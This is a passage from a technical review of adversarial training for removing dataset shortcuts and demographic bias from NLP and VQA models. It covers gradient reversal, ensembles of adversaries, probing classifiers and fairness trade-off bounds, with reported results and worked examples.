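The method's yes/no gains don't necessarily show better use of the image. Grand and Belinkov read the 77.6% on v1 as well above chance, but a model can score well above 50% on this test set's yes/no questions without looking at the image. In the v1 training set, "no" is the answer to about 90% of the questions that begin "Is there a…", and the test set reverses this. Suppose the reversal is exact. On these questions, a model that always answers "no" scores 90% on held-out training questions and 10% on the test set. A model that guesses at random scores about 50% on both, and one that always answers "yes" scores 10% and 90%. Switching from always "no" to always "yes" therefore raises the test score by 80 points without any better use of the image.

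Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, tested a guessing program on VQA-CP v2. It looks only at a question's opening words and guesses at random, favoring answers that were rare in training. It scored 83.3% on yes/no questions and 49.3% on number questions, better than all published methods they compared. On the remaining questions, which have too many possible answers for guessing to work, it scored 0.02%.

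This means that a yes/no gain on VQA-CP is not evidence of better use of the image. It doesn't prove that the adversarial models were guessing in reverse. On v2, their yes/no scores were 59.7% (Grand and Belinkov) and 65.5% (Ramakrishnan and colleagues, with UpDn), well below the random program's. But a model can end up with a reversed prior without training on the test answers. VQA-CP has no validation set with shifted answers, so both teams chose their adversarial weights by test score, which favors any setting that happens to shift the model's answers toward the test distribution.

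Teney and colleagues showed this effect with a method similar to the premise swapping Belinkov and colleagues used on NLI. They paired questions with random images and penalized the model for the probability it still gave to the original answer. On a yes/no question, probability taken from "no" mostly goes to "yes". With a heavy penalty, the overall test score rose from 38.8% to 55.4%, while accuracy on held-out training questions fell from 64.7% to 54.2%. Retraining on VQA v2, the usual check, lowered accuracy by less than three points, because that dataset's yes/no answers are nearly balanced and there is little imbalance to reverse. When they trained and tested only on "other" questions, the best setting gained 2.0 points on the test set and lost 2.3 on held-out questions, so any real improvement was small. A separate adversary works less directly, since it never penalizes the main classifier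 for giving the common answer.

Even a penalty with no information about the shortcut can produce a large gain. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) examined two non-adversarial methods that train a model to attend to image regions people had marked as relevant. These raised UpDn's score on VQA-CP v2 from 40.1% to 48.2% and 49.1%. Randomly chosen regions gave 48.1% and 49.1%. Shrestha and colleagues then dropped the regions and penalized the model for giving any answer a high score, right or wrong. Applying this penalty to a fixed 1% of the training data gave 48.9%. They conclude that such methods work by making the model unlearn the answer frequencies in the training data.

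That last penalty is close to the control the NLI experiments lacked, which would disturb training without targeting the shortcut. It gained 8.8 points, more than twice as much as Grand and Belinkov's adversary on the same test set, and lost only 1.8 points on ordinary VQA v2. The comparison is rough because the implementations differ, but an adversary should at least beat a penalty this crude before anyone credits its gain to debiasing.

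### Unstable training

Grand and Belinkov recorded the size of the gradients throughout training and found that the adversary made the question encoder's updates much noisier. An adversarial weight of 0.001 had no useful effect, and with weights above 1 many runs failed because the gradients exploded. In the work on tweets, large weights or too many adversaries also kept the model from learning the main task. The circling described earlier could contribute to the noise, but gradient sizes alone can't show whether it does.

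By contrast, Belinkov and colleagues found that much the same kind of adversary was fairly stable on NLI. The two sets of experiments differ in the number of labels, the loss function and the optimizer, any of which might explain the difference in stability.

Adversarial training remained unstable with larger pretrained encoders. In *BLIND*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) tried to use it as a baseline for removing race from a sentiment classifier and gender from an occupation classifier, both built on BERT or the similar DeBERTa. They found it "highly unstable and impractical" and left it out. They report no scores or settings, so it's hard to say whether more tuning would have made the method usable.

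They instead kept the second classifier but stopped its gradient from reaching the encoder. If this classifier gives the correct race or gender a probability of *p*, the example's main loss is weighted by (1 − *p*)^γ, so training relies less on examples that reveal the attribute. With BERT on tweets, a measure of the gap in correct classifications between the two dialect groups fell from 0.267 to 0.124, and accuracy fell from 77.9% to 76.2%. Training also collapsed with this method when γ was large enough.

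Others have tried to stabilize the adversarial game itself:

- **The entropy term.** Without it, SAN's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 began to fall once the adversary's weight passed about 0.2, and had dropped sharply by 0.35. With it, Ramakrishnan and colleagues could vary the weight over a much wider range.

- **A delayed start.** Grand and Belinkov switched the reversed gradient off for 2,000 training steps and raised it steadily over the next 4,000. This added 6.0 points on the v2 test set. On v1 it lowered the best score from 45.7% to 44.1%, and many runs still diverged. They suggest that v1's stronger shortcut takes hold before a delayed adversary can act.

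- **A fixed learning rate.** Grand and Belinkov also stopped lowering the learning rate during training, to keep the model and the adversary in step. They report much better stability, at a cost of 1.1 points to the unmodified model.

- **A different optimizer.** The Runge–Kutta methods of Acuna and colleagues add no settings to tune and tolerate higher learning rates, but their reported gains are in domain adaptation.

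- **Swapped labels.** *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2018) replaces gradient reversal with two alternating steps. The adversary learns to tell two domains apart, and then the encoder learns to make it give the opposite answer. This keeps the encoder's gradient from becoming too small early in training. It stabilized some initial experiments, though the paper advises trying both versions. With a thousand possible answers there is no single opposite, so a VQA encoder would need some other target, such as equal probability for every answer.

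## Training against several adversaries at once

Training InferSent against a single adversary left most of the hypothesis-only shortcut in its hypothesis vectors. Stacey and colleagues trained against as many as twenty adversaries and make the strongest claim so far that the shortcut can be removed. They report that the vectors contained significantly less of it and that the models did better on other datasets.

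### Averaging the adversaries' losses

Each of the *n* adversaries receives the hypothesis vector and predicts the NLI label. The objective is

min over E and C, max over A₁, …, Aₙ: (1 − λ) · L_task − (λ/*n*) · (L_adv,1 + … + L_adv,*n*)

Here λ lies between 0 and 1, so the adversarial term counts λ/(1 − λ) times as much as the task loss. That is 9 times as much at λ = 0.9 and 999 times at 0.999, the highest value tested. In their experiments on tweets, Elazar and Goldberg summed the adversaries' losses instead of averaging them, so ten adversaries affected the encoder much more strongly than one, and the network never learned its main task. Dividing the sum by the number of adversaries, *n*, avoids this.

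But if the losses are averaged, *n* identical adversaries have exactly the same effect as one, so the extra ones help only if they differ. A short calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests how they might. A linear adversary gives each label *a* the score *w*ₐ · *h* + *b*ₐ and turns the scores into probabilities *q*ₐ. The gradient of its loss is

∂L_adv/∂*h* = Σₐ (*q*ₐ − *y*ₐ) · *w*ₐ

where *y*ₐ is 1 for the right label and 0 for the others. The three coefficients add up to zero, so the gradient is always a combination of two vectors, *w*₁ − *w*₃ and *w*₂ − *w*₃. At any moment, one linear adversary can push the hypothesis vectors along only two directions, while twenty can push along forty. This matters more in a vector with 2,048 dimensions than in one with 256.

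A linear classifier's cross-entropy loss is convex, so it has no separate local minima. Twenty linear adversaries trained to completion on the same vectors would all make the same predictions, which makes them equivalent to a single adversary. Any advantage of the ensemble therefore depends on the adversaries starting from different random weights and not yet being fully trained on the encoder's current vectors.

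### Vector size and number of adversaries

Stacey and colleagues trained encoders with four vector sizes and scored each frozen encoder by the best of 20 new linear probes. Taking the best of 20 guards against a probe that happens to train badly, but all 20 are of the same kind.

| Adversaries in training | 256 dimensions | 512 dimensions | 1,024 dimensions | 2,048 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
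| None | 65% | 65% | 66% | 66% |
| 1 | 44% | 52% | 58% | 62% |
| 5 | 42% | 45% | 53% | 58% |
| 10 | 43% | 44% | 52% | 57% |
| 20 | 44% | 44% | 52% | 53% |

Chance is about 34%. At 2,048 dimensions, twenty adversaries reduced leakage from 32 points to 19. At 256 dimensions, a single adversary reduced leakage from 31 points to 10, and twenty did no better. The lowest score in the table is still 8 points above chance.

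The 53% is still an improvement on earlier results. It is well below the 63.26% that Belinkov and colleagues got from an encoder with random weights, while the single adversary's 62% is only slightly below it. The comparison is rough because the encoders and probes differed, but it suggests that the ensemble made the encoder discard or obscure cues that even an untrained network passes on.

Stacey and colleagues repeated the runs with one and five adversaries from ten random starts each to check whether the differences were due to chance. They corrected the p-values to account for testing four vector sizes.

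| Vector size | Mean probe accuracy, 1 adversary | Mean probe accuracy, 5 adversaries | p-value (bootstrap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 42.4% | 41.8% | 1 |
| 512 | 49.8% | 45.8% | < 0.0001 |
| 1,024 | 58.9% | 52.6% | < 0.0001 |
| 2,048 | 61.6% | 58.7% | 0.0105 |

A second test, the Mann–Whitney U-test, also found significant differences at every size except 256. Neither test covered the probe scores for twenty adversaries, so the evidence for the drop to 53% is weaker than the evidence for the drop to 58.7%.

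The ensemble also harmed the main task less. With a single adversary, λ values of 0.9 and above reduced the probe's accuracy, but NLI accuracy also fell sharply. With twenty adversaries, NLI accuracy did not fall even at the highest λ, where the adversarial term had 999 times the weight of the task loss. That weight should have overwhelmed the task loss, so the ensemble's gradients were probably very small, perhaps because those from different adversaries partly cancelled out.

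Stacey and colleagues also trained a separate hypothesis-only classifier alongside the single adversary, but didn't use it to train the encoder. At 2,048 dimensions, it reached 58% accuracy by the end of training, before they froze the encoder. This classifier had to keep up with the same changes in the encoder as the adversary did, so those changes alone can't have made the shortcut undetectable. The encoder seems to have adapted to defeat the adversary specifically, the only classifier whose gradient it received.

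### Linear and non-linear probes

All the probe scores above come from linear classifiers. Stacey and colleagues then tried non-linear classifiers, with three layers separated by tanh functions, using them as adversaries, as probes and as both.

| Adversaries | Probe | 512 dimensions, 5 adversaries | 2,048 dimensions, 10 adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | 44% | 56% |
| Linear | Non-linear | 66% | 66% |
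| Non-linear | Linear | 55% | 61% |
| Non-linear | Non-linear | 60% | 62% |

At 512 dimensions, after training against linear adversaries, leakage is 10 points when measured with a linear probe and 32 when measured with a non-linear one. An encoder trained without an adversary has about 32 points of leakage when measured with a linear probe. Most of the shortcut therefore remained in the vector, in a form that a linear classifier can't detect.

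The paper doesn't report non-linear probe scores for untreated encoders, so it's hard to say exactly how much bias the training removed. A hypothesis-only InferSent model trained from scratch scores about 69% on SNLI. If a non-linear probe on an untreated encoder could reach roughly 69% at most, the linear adversaries lowered probe accuracy by only about 3 points.

The non-linear probe scores 66% at both 512 and 2,048 dimensions, although small vectors appear much easier to debias than large ones when measured with linear probes. Vector size seems to affect how easily linear classifiers can detect the shortcut, but there is little sign that it affects how much of the shortcut remains.

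Non-linear adversaries lowered the non-linear probe's accuracy to between 60% and 62%, but they protected against linear probes less well than linear adversaries did. In theory, a perfect non-linear adversary would protect against both kinds of probe, because a non-linear network can imitate a linear one almost exactly. These adversaries must therefore have been some way from their optimum. Stacey and colleagues suggest that non-linear adversaries may need larger ensembles, but did not test this.

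### Whether blocking a linear probe is enough

Stacey and colleagues argue that the right probe depends on the type of classifier the model uses. If a type of classifier can't relearn the shortcut from the frozen vectors, they call that "a guarantee" that the shortcut won't influence a model that uses it. On this view, the non-linear probe's 66% doesn't matter if the task classifier is linear.

However, their linear probes relearned part of the shortcut. The property they need is what *LEACE* (2023) calls linear guardedness, which holds only if no linear predictor does better than a constant guess. Their probes did better, with an accuracy of 44%.

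Their task classifier was probably not linear either. They call it a multilayer perceptron, a network with at least one hidden layer, and apply it to InferSent's usual combination of the two sentence vectors. They use the same notation for adversaries that were linear in the main experiments, so the label alone is not conclusive. But they say they followed the set-up of Belinkov and colleagues, whose task classifier has a hidden layer of 512 units. A classifier with a hidden layer can use non-linear traces of the shortcut, so 66% is the more relevant score.

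Even a linear task classifier's predictions may reveal an attribute that linear probes can't find. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) studied this problem in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*. Suppose again that an encoder stores *z* as the product of two components, each +1 or −1. The examples lie at the four corners of a square, and *z* depends on whether the two signs agree, so no linear probe can predict it. If a linear classifier trained with four labels has weight vectors that are large multiples of (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), its prediction identifies the corner, which determines *z*.

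Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that predictions can't leak the attribute if the attribute and the task each have only two values and the guarantee covers probes that threshold a weighted sum. Ordinary probes minimise cross-entropy instead, and they can fail even when a threshold rule works. Suppose *h* is a single number. For label A it is 1 three times out of four and −3 otherwise, and for label B it is −1 three times out of four and 3 otherwise. Both averages are zero, so the best logistic regression ignores *h* and always answers 50%. Yet the rule "A if *h* is positive" is right 75% of the time. A task classifier trained with the premise as well could end up using such a rule.

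The proof for two values doesn't apply to NLI, which has three labels. These constructed examples show that a linear probe's failure doesn't provide the guarantee that Stacey and colleagues describe, though they don't show that InferSent leaks in this way.

### Accuracy on thirteen test sets

Stacey and colleagues also tested their models on other datasets and compared them with product of experts, which trains the main model in combination with a hypothesis-only model so that the main model learns what the hypothesis-only model can't explain. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019) had proposed this version in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* as an alternative to adversarial training. They objected to adversarial training because the features behind the shortcut may include information that NLI requires, so removing them from the sentence vector can hurt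 the model.

The table shows changes in percentage points for models trained on SNLI.

| Test set | Unmodified | 1 adversary | 20 adversaries | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-One-RTE | 61.24% | −2.3 | +1.3 | +1.8 |
| DPR | 46.30% | +2.9 | +0.9 | 0.0 |
| FN+ | 38.43% | +6.8 | +12.2 | +0.7 |
| GLUE diagnostic set | 43.12% | +0.6 | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| JOCI | 40.77% | +0.8 | +1.6 | +1.1 |
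| MNLI matched | 53.38% | +0.8 | +0.8 | −0.3 |
| MNLI mismatched | 52.91% | −0.5 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| MPE | 57.30% | −0.4 | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| SciTail | 47.98% | +0.5 | +0.5 | −1.1 |
| SICK | 50.61% | 0.4 (no sign given) | −0.4 | +1.7 |
| SNLI-hard | 65.72% | +1.2 | +1.7 | +4.2 |
| SNLI | 83.29% | +0.2 | +0.8 | −3.9 |
| SPR | 30.35% | +10.3 | +13.5 | +9.2 |
| Average | | +1.6 | +2.5 | +1.2 |

Two datasets account for most of the averages. With twenty adversaries, the changes add up to 32.3 points, of which FN+ and SPR contribute 25.7. Without those two, the average gains over the other eleven test sets are:

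- 20 adversaries: (32.3 − 25.7)/11 = 0.6 points
- 1 adversary: (21.3 − 17.1)/11 = 0.4 points
- Product of experts: (15.8 − 9.9)/11 = 0.5 points

The figure for one adversary drops to 0.3 if its change on SICK was −0.4, which the paper's count of tied results implies.

The gains on FN+ and SPR are hard to attribute to better reasoning, because the ensemble mostly brought an unusually poor baseline closer to chance. Both datasets have two labels, so random guessing would score 50%, but the unmodified model scored 38.4% on FN+ and 30.3% on SPR. Training with twenty adversaries raised these scores to 50.6% and 43.9%. The unmodified model of Belinkov and colleagues had already scored 50.87% and 52.48%.

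Tuning may also have contributed. azpoliak's code repository for the 2019 experiments, *Robust NLI Using Adversarial Learning*, lists the adversarial weights behind each test score. SPR and FN+ had the strongest combinations of weights, while SNLI-hard had the same weak ones as ordinary SNLI. Stacey and colleagues say they chose their settings by validation accuracy, as in those experiments. If they also chose them separately for each dataset, their adversarial models had an advantage that the unmodified model lacked.

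The average also includes SNLI, the dataset the models trained on. Product of experts lost 3.9 points there, which is expected of a method that stops using the shortcut. When SNLI, FN+ and SPR are all left out, product of experts has the largest average gain, at 1.0 point, compared with 0.6 for twenty adversaries and 0.4 for one.

On SNLI-hard, the gain over the unmodified model was statistically significant with twenty adversaries (p = 0.015), but not with one. Product of experts gained more than twice as much as the twenty-adversary ensemble, and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report a gain of 4.8 points in their own InferSent experiments. Since a third of SNLI's test pairs are hard, we can calculate that product of experts lost about 8 points on the easy pairs, while the ensemble gained about 0.4.

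Only product of experts shows the pattern expected of a model that relies less on the shortcut. The ensemble's small gains on both kinds of pair look more like a general benefit, such as less overfitting. The ensemble may still rely slightly less on the shortcut while also comparing the two sentences better, but the scores can't separate these effects.

Stacey and colleagues also conclude that models generalise better when training removes more of the shortcut. However, they measured leakage in unidirectional encoders and accuracy on other datasets in bidirectional ones. They give no probe scores for the bidirectional encoders, so we can't tell whether the models that did best on other datasets also leaked least.

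### Focusing the adversary on give-away phrases

In *HypoNLI*, Liu and colleagues also used gradient reversal to train InferSent against one, two or three adversaries. Two worked best, but changing which examples the classifiers focus on helped more. The team suspected that an adversary disturbs the encoder even on sentences that contain no shortcut, so they used their list of give-away phrases to guide the adversary.

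An example counts as biased if its hypothesis contains one of these phrases, with the same 70% threshold as in their filtering experiment. In the "guided" version, biased examples count five times as much in the adversary's loss, and the remaining examples count five times as much in the task classifier's loss. Another version raises these weights by 0.5 during training whenever the accuracy gap between easy and hard validation examples reaches 15 points on SNLI (10 on MNLI). It lowers them again when the gap is smaller, but never below their starting values.

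| Model trained on SNLI | All | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 84.5% | 97.2% | 58.9% |
| Guided weights, no adversary | 84.1% | 95.5% | 61.7% |
| Adversary, no guidance | 81.6% | 92.5% | 59.9% |
| Adversary, guided weights | 82.2% | 86.9% | 63.3% |
| Adversary, guided and adjusted weights | 80.9% | 78.2% | 67.3% |

The easy and hard sets here were built from the phrase list, so the hard set is not the same as SNLI-hard. The last model scores 8.4 points higher than InferSent on hard examples and 19 points lower on easy ones, and has the smallest gap between easy and hard accuracy. On MNLI, hard accuracy also rises, from 54.4% to 58.8%, while overall accuracy falls from 70.4% to 66.5%.

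The adversary's own contribution is much smaller. Using the adversary without guidance gained 1.0 point on hard examples and lost 4.7 on easy ones, while using guided weights without an adversary gained 2.8 and lost 1.7. Combining the two did better than either alone, but Liu and colleagues did not report results for adjusted weights without an adversary, so it's unclear how much the adversary contributes to the best result.

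The hard set also seems to contain only 327 pairs, so one percentage point corresponds to about three pairs. The paper lists 327 easy pairs and 1,760 hard ones, but these numbers appear to be swapped, since phrases that usually indicate the right label should produce more easy pairs than hard ones.

As with the filtering, Liu and colleagues used the same phrase list for training and testing, which favours their method. Their results show that the predictions depended less on the listed phrases. They did not run a frozen-encoder test, so the results do not show whether the hypothesis vector still encoded those phrases.

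### Forcing the adversaries to differ

An ensemble of linear adversaries gains nothing once its members agree, and non-linear ones can also end up looking for the same traces. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, added a penalty to keep them apart. If *H*ᵢ is the table of hidden features that adversary *i* computes for a batch of examples, the penalty is

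L_diff = λ_diff · Σ over *i* ≠ *j* of ‖*H*ᵢᵀ*H*ⱼ‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Each entry multiplies a feature of one adversary by a feature of another and adds up the products over the batch. The penalty is therefore zero if the adversaries' features don't overlap. It is also zero if the features all shrink to nothing, so too large a weight stops the adversaries from learning.

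They tested this on tweets with the dialect labels that Elazar and Goldberg had used as a proxy for race. The task was to tell happy tweets from sad ones. In training, 80% of the African-American English tweets were happy and 80% of the Standard American English ones were sad, while the test data were balanced. A frozen DeepMoji model encoded each tweet, and the adversaries acted on two trainable layers above it. All results are averages of ten runs.

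| Model | Task accuracy | Gap in true positive rate | Gap in true negative rate | Linear probe on hidden layer | Linear probe on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 71.6% | 31.8 | 48.4 | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| 1 adversary | 74.3% | 13.0 | 28.6 | 84.3% | 61.5% |
| 3 adversaries | 74.1% | 12.0 | 31.8 | 85.3% | 63.2% |
| 3 adversaries with penalty | 74.5% | 8.4 | 24.7 | 84.5% | 61.1% |

The gaps are differences between the two dialect groups in percentage points, and chance accuracy for the probes is 50%. Three ordinary adversaries did no better overall than one. Han and colleagues found that the adversaries tended to learn similar features without the penalty. Adding it made predictions fairer and training more stable, but using five or eight adversaries instead of three helped little.

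A linear probe, however, still recovered dialect from the hidden layer with about 84% to 85% accuracy, whichever adversaries were used. The adversaries were three-layer non-linear networks, so training again failed against a simpler classifier that they should have been able to imitate.

Han and colleagues partly blame the fixed encoder and recommend training it against the adversary as well. But the fixed encoder can't be the whole explanation, because the trainable layers could have discarded the dialect information. Removing that information by projection lowered the linear probe's accuracy to 66.6% with the same fixed encoder, though task accuracy fell to 68.5%.

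Adversarial training nevertheless reduced the gap in true positive rates from 31.8 points to 8.4. The output also contained less information about dialect, although the layer just below it contained almost as much as before. The output layer had apparently learned to rely less on the dialect information it still received.

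## Why a classifier is an unreliable guide to what was removed

Most of the evidence so far depends on how well a classifier predicts the shortcut from a representation. But when the shortcut is correlated with the label, a classifier can predict the shortcut well from features that the task needs. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that adversaries and probes are therefore poor proxies for the shortcut. They prove this for a simplified case and test it on joint encoders, which need a different kind of adversary.

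### The adversary on a joint encoder

A joint encoder such as BERT produces no separate hypothesis vector for an adversary to use. If the adversary instead predicted the NLI label from the vector for the whole pair, its training would work against the task. At λ = 1, the two gradients reaching the encoder would roughly cancel.

The adversary therefore has to predict a specific, labelled attribute. Kumar and colleagues chose negation in MNLI. Their shortcut label *z* is +1 if the hypothesis contains a word such as "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", and −1 otherwise. They also merged entailment and neutral, so the task label *y* is +1 for contradiction and −1 otherwise. The objective is still L_task − λ · L_adv, and the task classifier and adversary are both linear and take the same vector as input.

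This adversary covers only the cues on its list. An adversary for negation, for example, does not target "sleeping" or "cat", which also signal contradiction in SNLI. The hypothesis-only adversary needed no list, but an adversary on a joint encoder could in principle target cues that involve both sentences, such as the word overlap that HANS tests.

Removal also hurts task performance more here than with InferSent, because the task classifier uses the same vector as the adversary and loses whatever information the adversary removes.

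### Two features, four kinds of example

Kumar and colleagues start with conditions in which a probe should easily find the shortcut and nothing else. The representation is frozen and splits neatly into task features and shortcut features. A linear rule using only the shortcut features predicts *z* perfectly. The probe is a maximum-margin classifier, which is linear and maximizes the margin, the distance from its boundary to the nearest example. Logistic regression approaches the same solution on separable data if training continues long enough.

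Kumar and colleagues also assume that the task features predict *z* on the examples nearest the boundary of a clean probe, which is one that uses only the shortcut features. They prove that the maximum-margin probe then gives some weight to the task features, even though this does not improve its accuracy.

A small example, constructed for this report, has one task feature *t* and one shortcut feature *s*. Each row makes up a quarter of the data.

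| Example | *t* | *s* | *t* + 2*s* | 2*t* + *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, negation | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Contradiction, no negation | 3 | −3 | −3 | 3 |
| No contradiction, no negation | −1 | −1 | −3 | −3 |
| No contradiction, negation | −3 | 3 | 3 | −3 |

The sign of *s* alone identifies negation, with a margin of 1. The rule *t* + 2*s* also classifies every example correctly and has a larger margin, 3/√5 ≈ 1.34, so the maximum-margin probe learns this rule instead. A third of the probe's total weight is then on the task feature *t*.

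The proof rotates the clean probe slightly towards the task features while keeping the length of its weight vector fixed. In the example, a rotation of 10° multiplies the weight on *s* by 0.985 and puts a weight of 0.174 on *t*. The examples nearest the boundary, where *t* and *s* agree, move from a distance of 1 to 1.16. The other examples move closer, from 3 to 2.43, but are still farther away than the nearest ones. A small enough rotation always works, because the reduction in the weight on *s* grows with the square of the angle, while the weight on *t* grows with the angle itself.

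An adversary with the weights of *t* + 2*s* would send back a misleading gradient, which moves the task feature *t* by one unit for every two units it moves the shortcut feature *s*. In a contradiction that contains a negation, this gradient pushes *t* from 1 towards zero, where the task classifier can no longer detect the contradiction.

### The theorem on adversarial training

The theorem on adversarial training concerns the shortcut features that remain. It does not prove that training damages the task features. Kumar and colleagues prove that kind of damage in a separate theorem about projection methods, which they also criticise.

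A trainable linear layer on top of the frozen features lets the encoder change. The task classifier is linear and uses only one direction of the layer's output, so the proof reduces the output to a single number. The adversary multiplies this number by a weight and predicts *z* from the sign of the product.

By the same argument about margins, the task classifier also gets a larger margin from a mixture of features. In the example, a clean encoder would output *t*, with a margin of 1. An encoder that outputs 2*t* + *s* classifies the same examples correctly with a margin of 1.34. Because both encoders get the task right, their outputs have the same sign on every training example. The adversary receives only that sign, so its accuracy is 50% in both cases. The theorem generalizes this example. It states that some encoder uses the shortcut features, has a larger task margin than the clean encoder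 and gives the adversary exactly the same accuracy.

The theorem also shows that, under two more assumptions, the combined objective can also favour the encoder that uses the shortcut. The task label and the shortcut label must agree on the examples nearest the clean task boundary, and the shortcut features must help the task on those examples more than they help the adversary on its own worst examples.

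Gradient reversal normally uses cross-entropy instead of accuracy or margins, but cross-entropy creates the same kind of incentive in this example. A linear adversary's lowest possible loss is 0.59 on the output *t* and ln 2, or 0.69, on 2*t* + *s*. The encoder therefore raises the adversary's loss by mixing in the shortcut.

A stronger probe would not correct the mistake. A non-linear probe can predict negation perfectly from *t*, because the two labels agree when the size of *t* is 1 and disagree when it is 3. No probe can do better than 50% from 2*t* + *s*, because the output is 3 for every contradiction and −3 for everything else, and half of each group contains negation. The frozen-encoder test would therefore give the clean encoder the worst possible score and the shortcut-using encoder a perfect one.

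Yet the second encoder relies on negation. Given a new contradiction with *t* = 1 and *s* = −3, it wrongly outputs −1, while the clean encoder gets the answer right. Kumar and colleagues define a shortcut feature as one whose value changes when someone changes the shortcut in the input, and a probe doesn't measure that change.

The example also shows that equal group sizes are not always enough. Negation is equally common among contradictions and other pairs overall, but it correlates with contradiction only among the examples nearest the boundary.

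Still, the theorem covers a narrow case. It proves that a bad encoder exists and can be preferable, but does not show how often training produces one. Its adversary has no hidden layer and effectively receives one number, whereas a real adversary receives the whole vector. Kumar and colleagues consider the assumption of a frozen representation the main limitation, and their experiments drop it.

People also disagree about how much such constructions matter in practice. In a comment on the LessWrong post *a mystery about high dimensional concept encoding*, Ravfogel, who developed the projection method being criticised, accepts that the constructions exist but calls the methods "effective in practice". He was discussing projection, so his comment is little evidence about whether adversarial training works.

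### Negation, tweets and padded sentences

Kumar and colleagues ran their main experiments with RoBERTa and repeated them with BERT. They trained the encoder, task classifier and adversary together for 20 passes through the data. Each of the three real datasets is a sample of 10,000 examples, with 80% used for training. The shortcuts are negation in MNLI, gender in Elazar and Goldberg's mention task, and race in their sentiment task.

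To vary the strength of the shortcut, they changed the share κ of examples in which the task label and the shortcut label agree. At κ = 0.5 the labels are unrelated, and at κ = 1 they always agree. The remaining examples form the minority group, such as contradictions without negation words. A model that relies on the shortcut should do badly on that group, so they define a spuriousness score:

ψ = |1 − (model's minority accuracy) / (clean model's minority accuracy)|

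If a clean model gets 80% of the minority examples right and the tested model gets 60%, the score is 0.25. The clean model's accuracy is estimated by training a model on examples with only one value of the shortcut, so that it has no correlation to learn. For MNLI, these are the examples without negation words. That model may be a poor baseline because it has to classify hypotheses with negation, which it never saw in training.

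Adversarial training produced these changes compared with ordinary training:

| Dataset | Shortcut | Spuriousness score after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, contradiction or not | Negation words | Lower at every κ, but well above zero |
| Tweets, mention or not | Gender | No significant reduction |
| Tweets, sentiment | Race | No significant reduction |
| Synthetic sentences | Length | Above zero, compared with zero for ordinary training |

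These results come from favourable settings, because Kumar and colleagues tried adversarial weights between 0.00001 and 2 and kept the one that reduced the spuriousness score most without hurting task performance. No weight brought the score to zero. In their objective, the weight also multiplies the adversary's own loss, so a small weight may have slowed the adversary's learning.

On MNLI, the adversary's accuracy stopped falling at roughly κ, which would be expected even if debiasing had completely succeeded. At κ = 0.8, a vector containing only the correct task label would still let a probe predict negation with 80% accuracy. Accuracy therefore shouldn't be expected to fall to chance, and you can't tell from a probe score of 80% whether you have that ideal vector or one that still contains negation. Elazar and Goldberg avoided this problem on their unbalanced tweets by training and testing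 the probe on balanced ones.

Kumar and colleagues also probed a clean MNLI model, which had seen no negation words in fine-tuning. The probe scored about 50% at κ = 0.5, but its score rose as they increased κ in the probe's data. The encoder hadn't changed, so the rise came from the correlation. If this probe was trained as briefly as those in their projection experiments, with one pass through the data at a learning rate of 0.00001, it might have scored 50% because it missed negation that was there.

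The synthetic data allow a direct test of whether the model relies on a shortcut. Each sentence has ten words, and the task is to tell number words such as "fifteen" from other words such as "balloon". Kumar and colleagues make length a shortcut by adding the word "pad" ten times to sentences with number words. The encoder adds up fixed GloVe vectors and passes the sum through a trainable hidden layer. The test is to add or remove the padding and measure how much the predicted probability changes. The size of this change correlated with the spuriousness score at 0.83 when 10% of the labels were flipped and 0.95 when 30% were, although the reported p-values imply only about six data points for each correlation.

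With no flipped labels, neither ordinary nor adversarial training led the model to use length. With 10% flipped, only adversarial training produced a nonzero spuriousness score, so label noise seems to matter here. Adding dropout reduced the model's reliance on length.

Kumar and colleagues' most serious criticism is that adversarial training can make a clean model start using the shortcut. They trained models on data with κ = 0.5, then continued training with an adversary on correlated data. The spuriousness score rose on both MNLI and the synthetic sentences. The rise on MNLI may be due to the new data, since ordinary training on correlated data also produces a high score there. The synthetic results are better evidence against the adversary, because ordinary training had not led those models to use length. Kumar and colleagues propose routinely checking that a removal method does not make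 a clean model depend on the shortcut.

### Independence and the error rate

Even a perfect adversary can't avoid all the costs of removal. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a lower bound on the errors of any classifier whose representation is independent of a binary attribute. They had gender and race in mind, but the attribute could equally be the presence of negation. Let Err₁ be the error rate on examples with the attribute and Err₀ the rate on examples without it. For a task with two labels,

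Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |P(*y* = 1 | attribute) − P(*y* = 1 | no attribute)|

The proof needs only three steps:

1. In each group, the share of positive predictions differs from the share of positive labels by at most the group's error rate, since every unit of difference requires a mistake.

2. If the representation is independent of the attribute, so are the predictions, and both groups get the same share of positive predictions.

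3. The mistakes in the two groups must together cover the whole difference between their label rates.

Suppose that 80% of the hypotheses with negation are contradictions, compared with 20% of the others. If a classifier predicts contradiction equally often in both groups, its error rates in the two groups add up to at least 60%, so at least one of them is 30% or more. If the groups are equally large, its overall accuracy can't exceed 70%, whereas a classifier that used only the presence of negation would get 80%.

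The limit can also be used to test a representation without a probe. Elazar and Goldberg's adversarial encoder reached 76.8% accuracy on unbalanced sentiment data. If the test tweets had an 80/20 split with equal groups, that accuracy is above the limit, so the encoder's representation can't have been independent of race on those tweets.

The bound gives both groups equal weight, whatever their size, so removing a rare cue can have little effect on overall accuracy. All 52 SNLI hypotheses with "Nobody" are contradictions, compared with about a third of the rest. The two groups' error rates must therefore add up to at least about 0.67, but if all the errors fall on those 52 hypotheses, that can mean only about 35 mistakes in more than half a million pairs.

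It also doesn't limit InferSent in the same way, because the premise vector allows predictions that are not independent of the shortcut. A model could therefore discard the letter *c* in the artificial dataset without performing worse.

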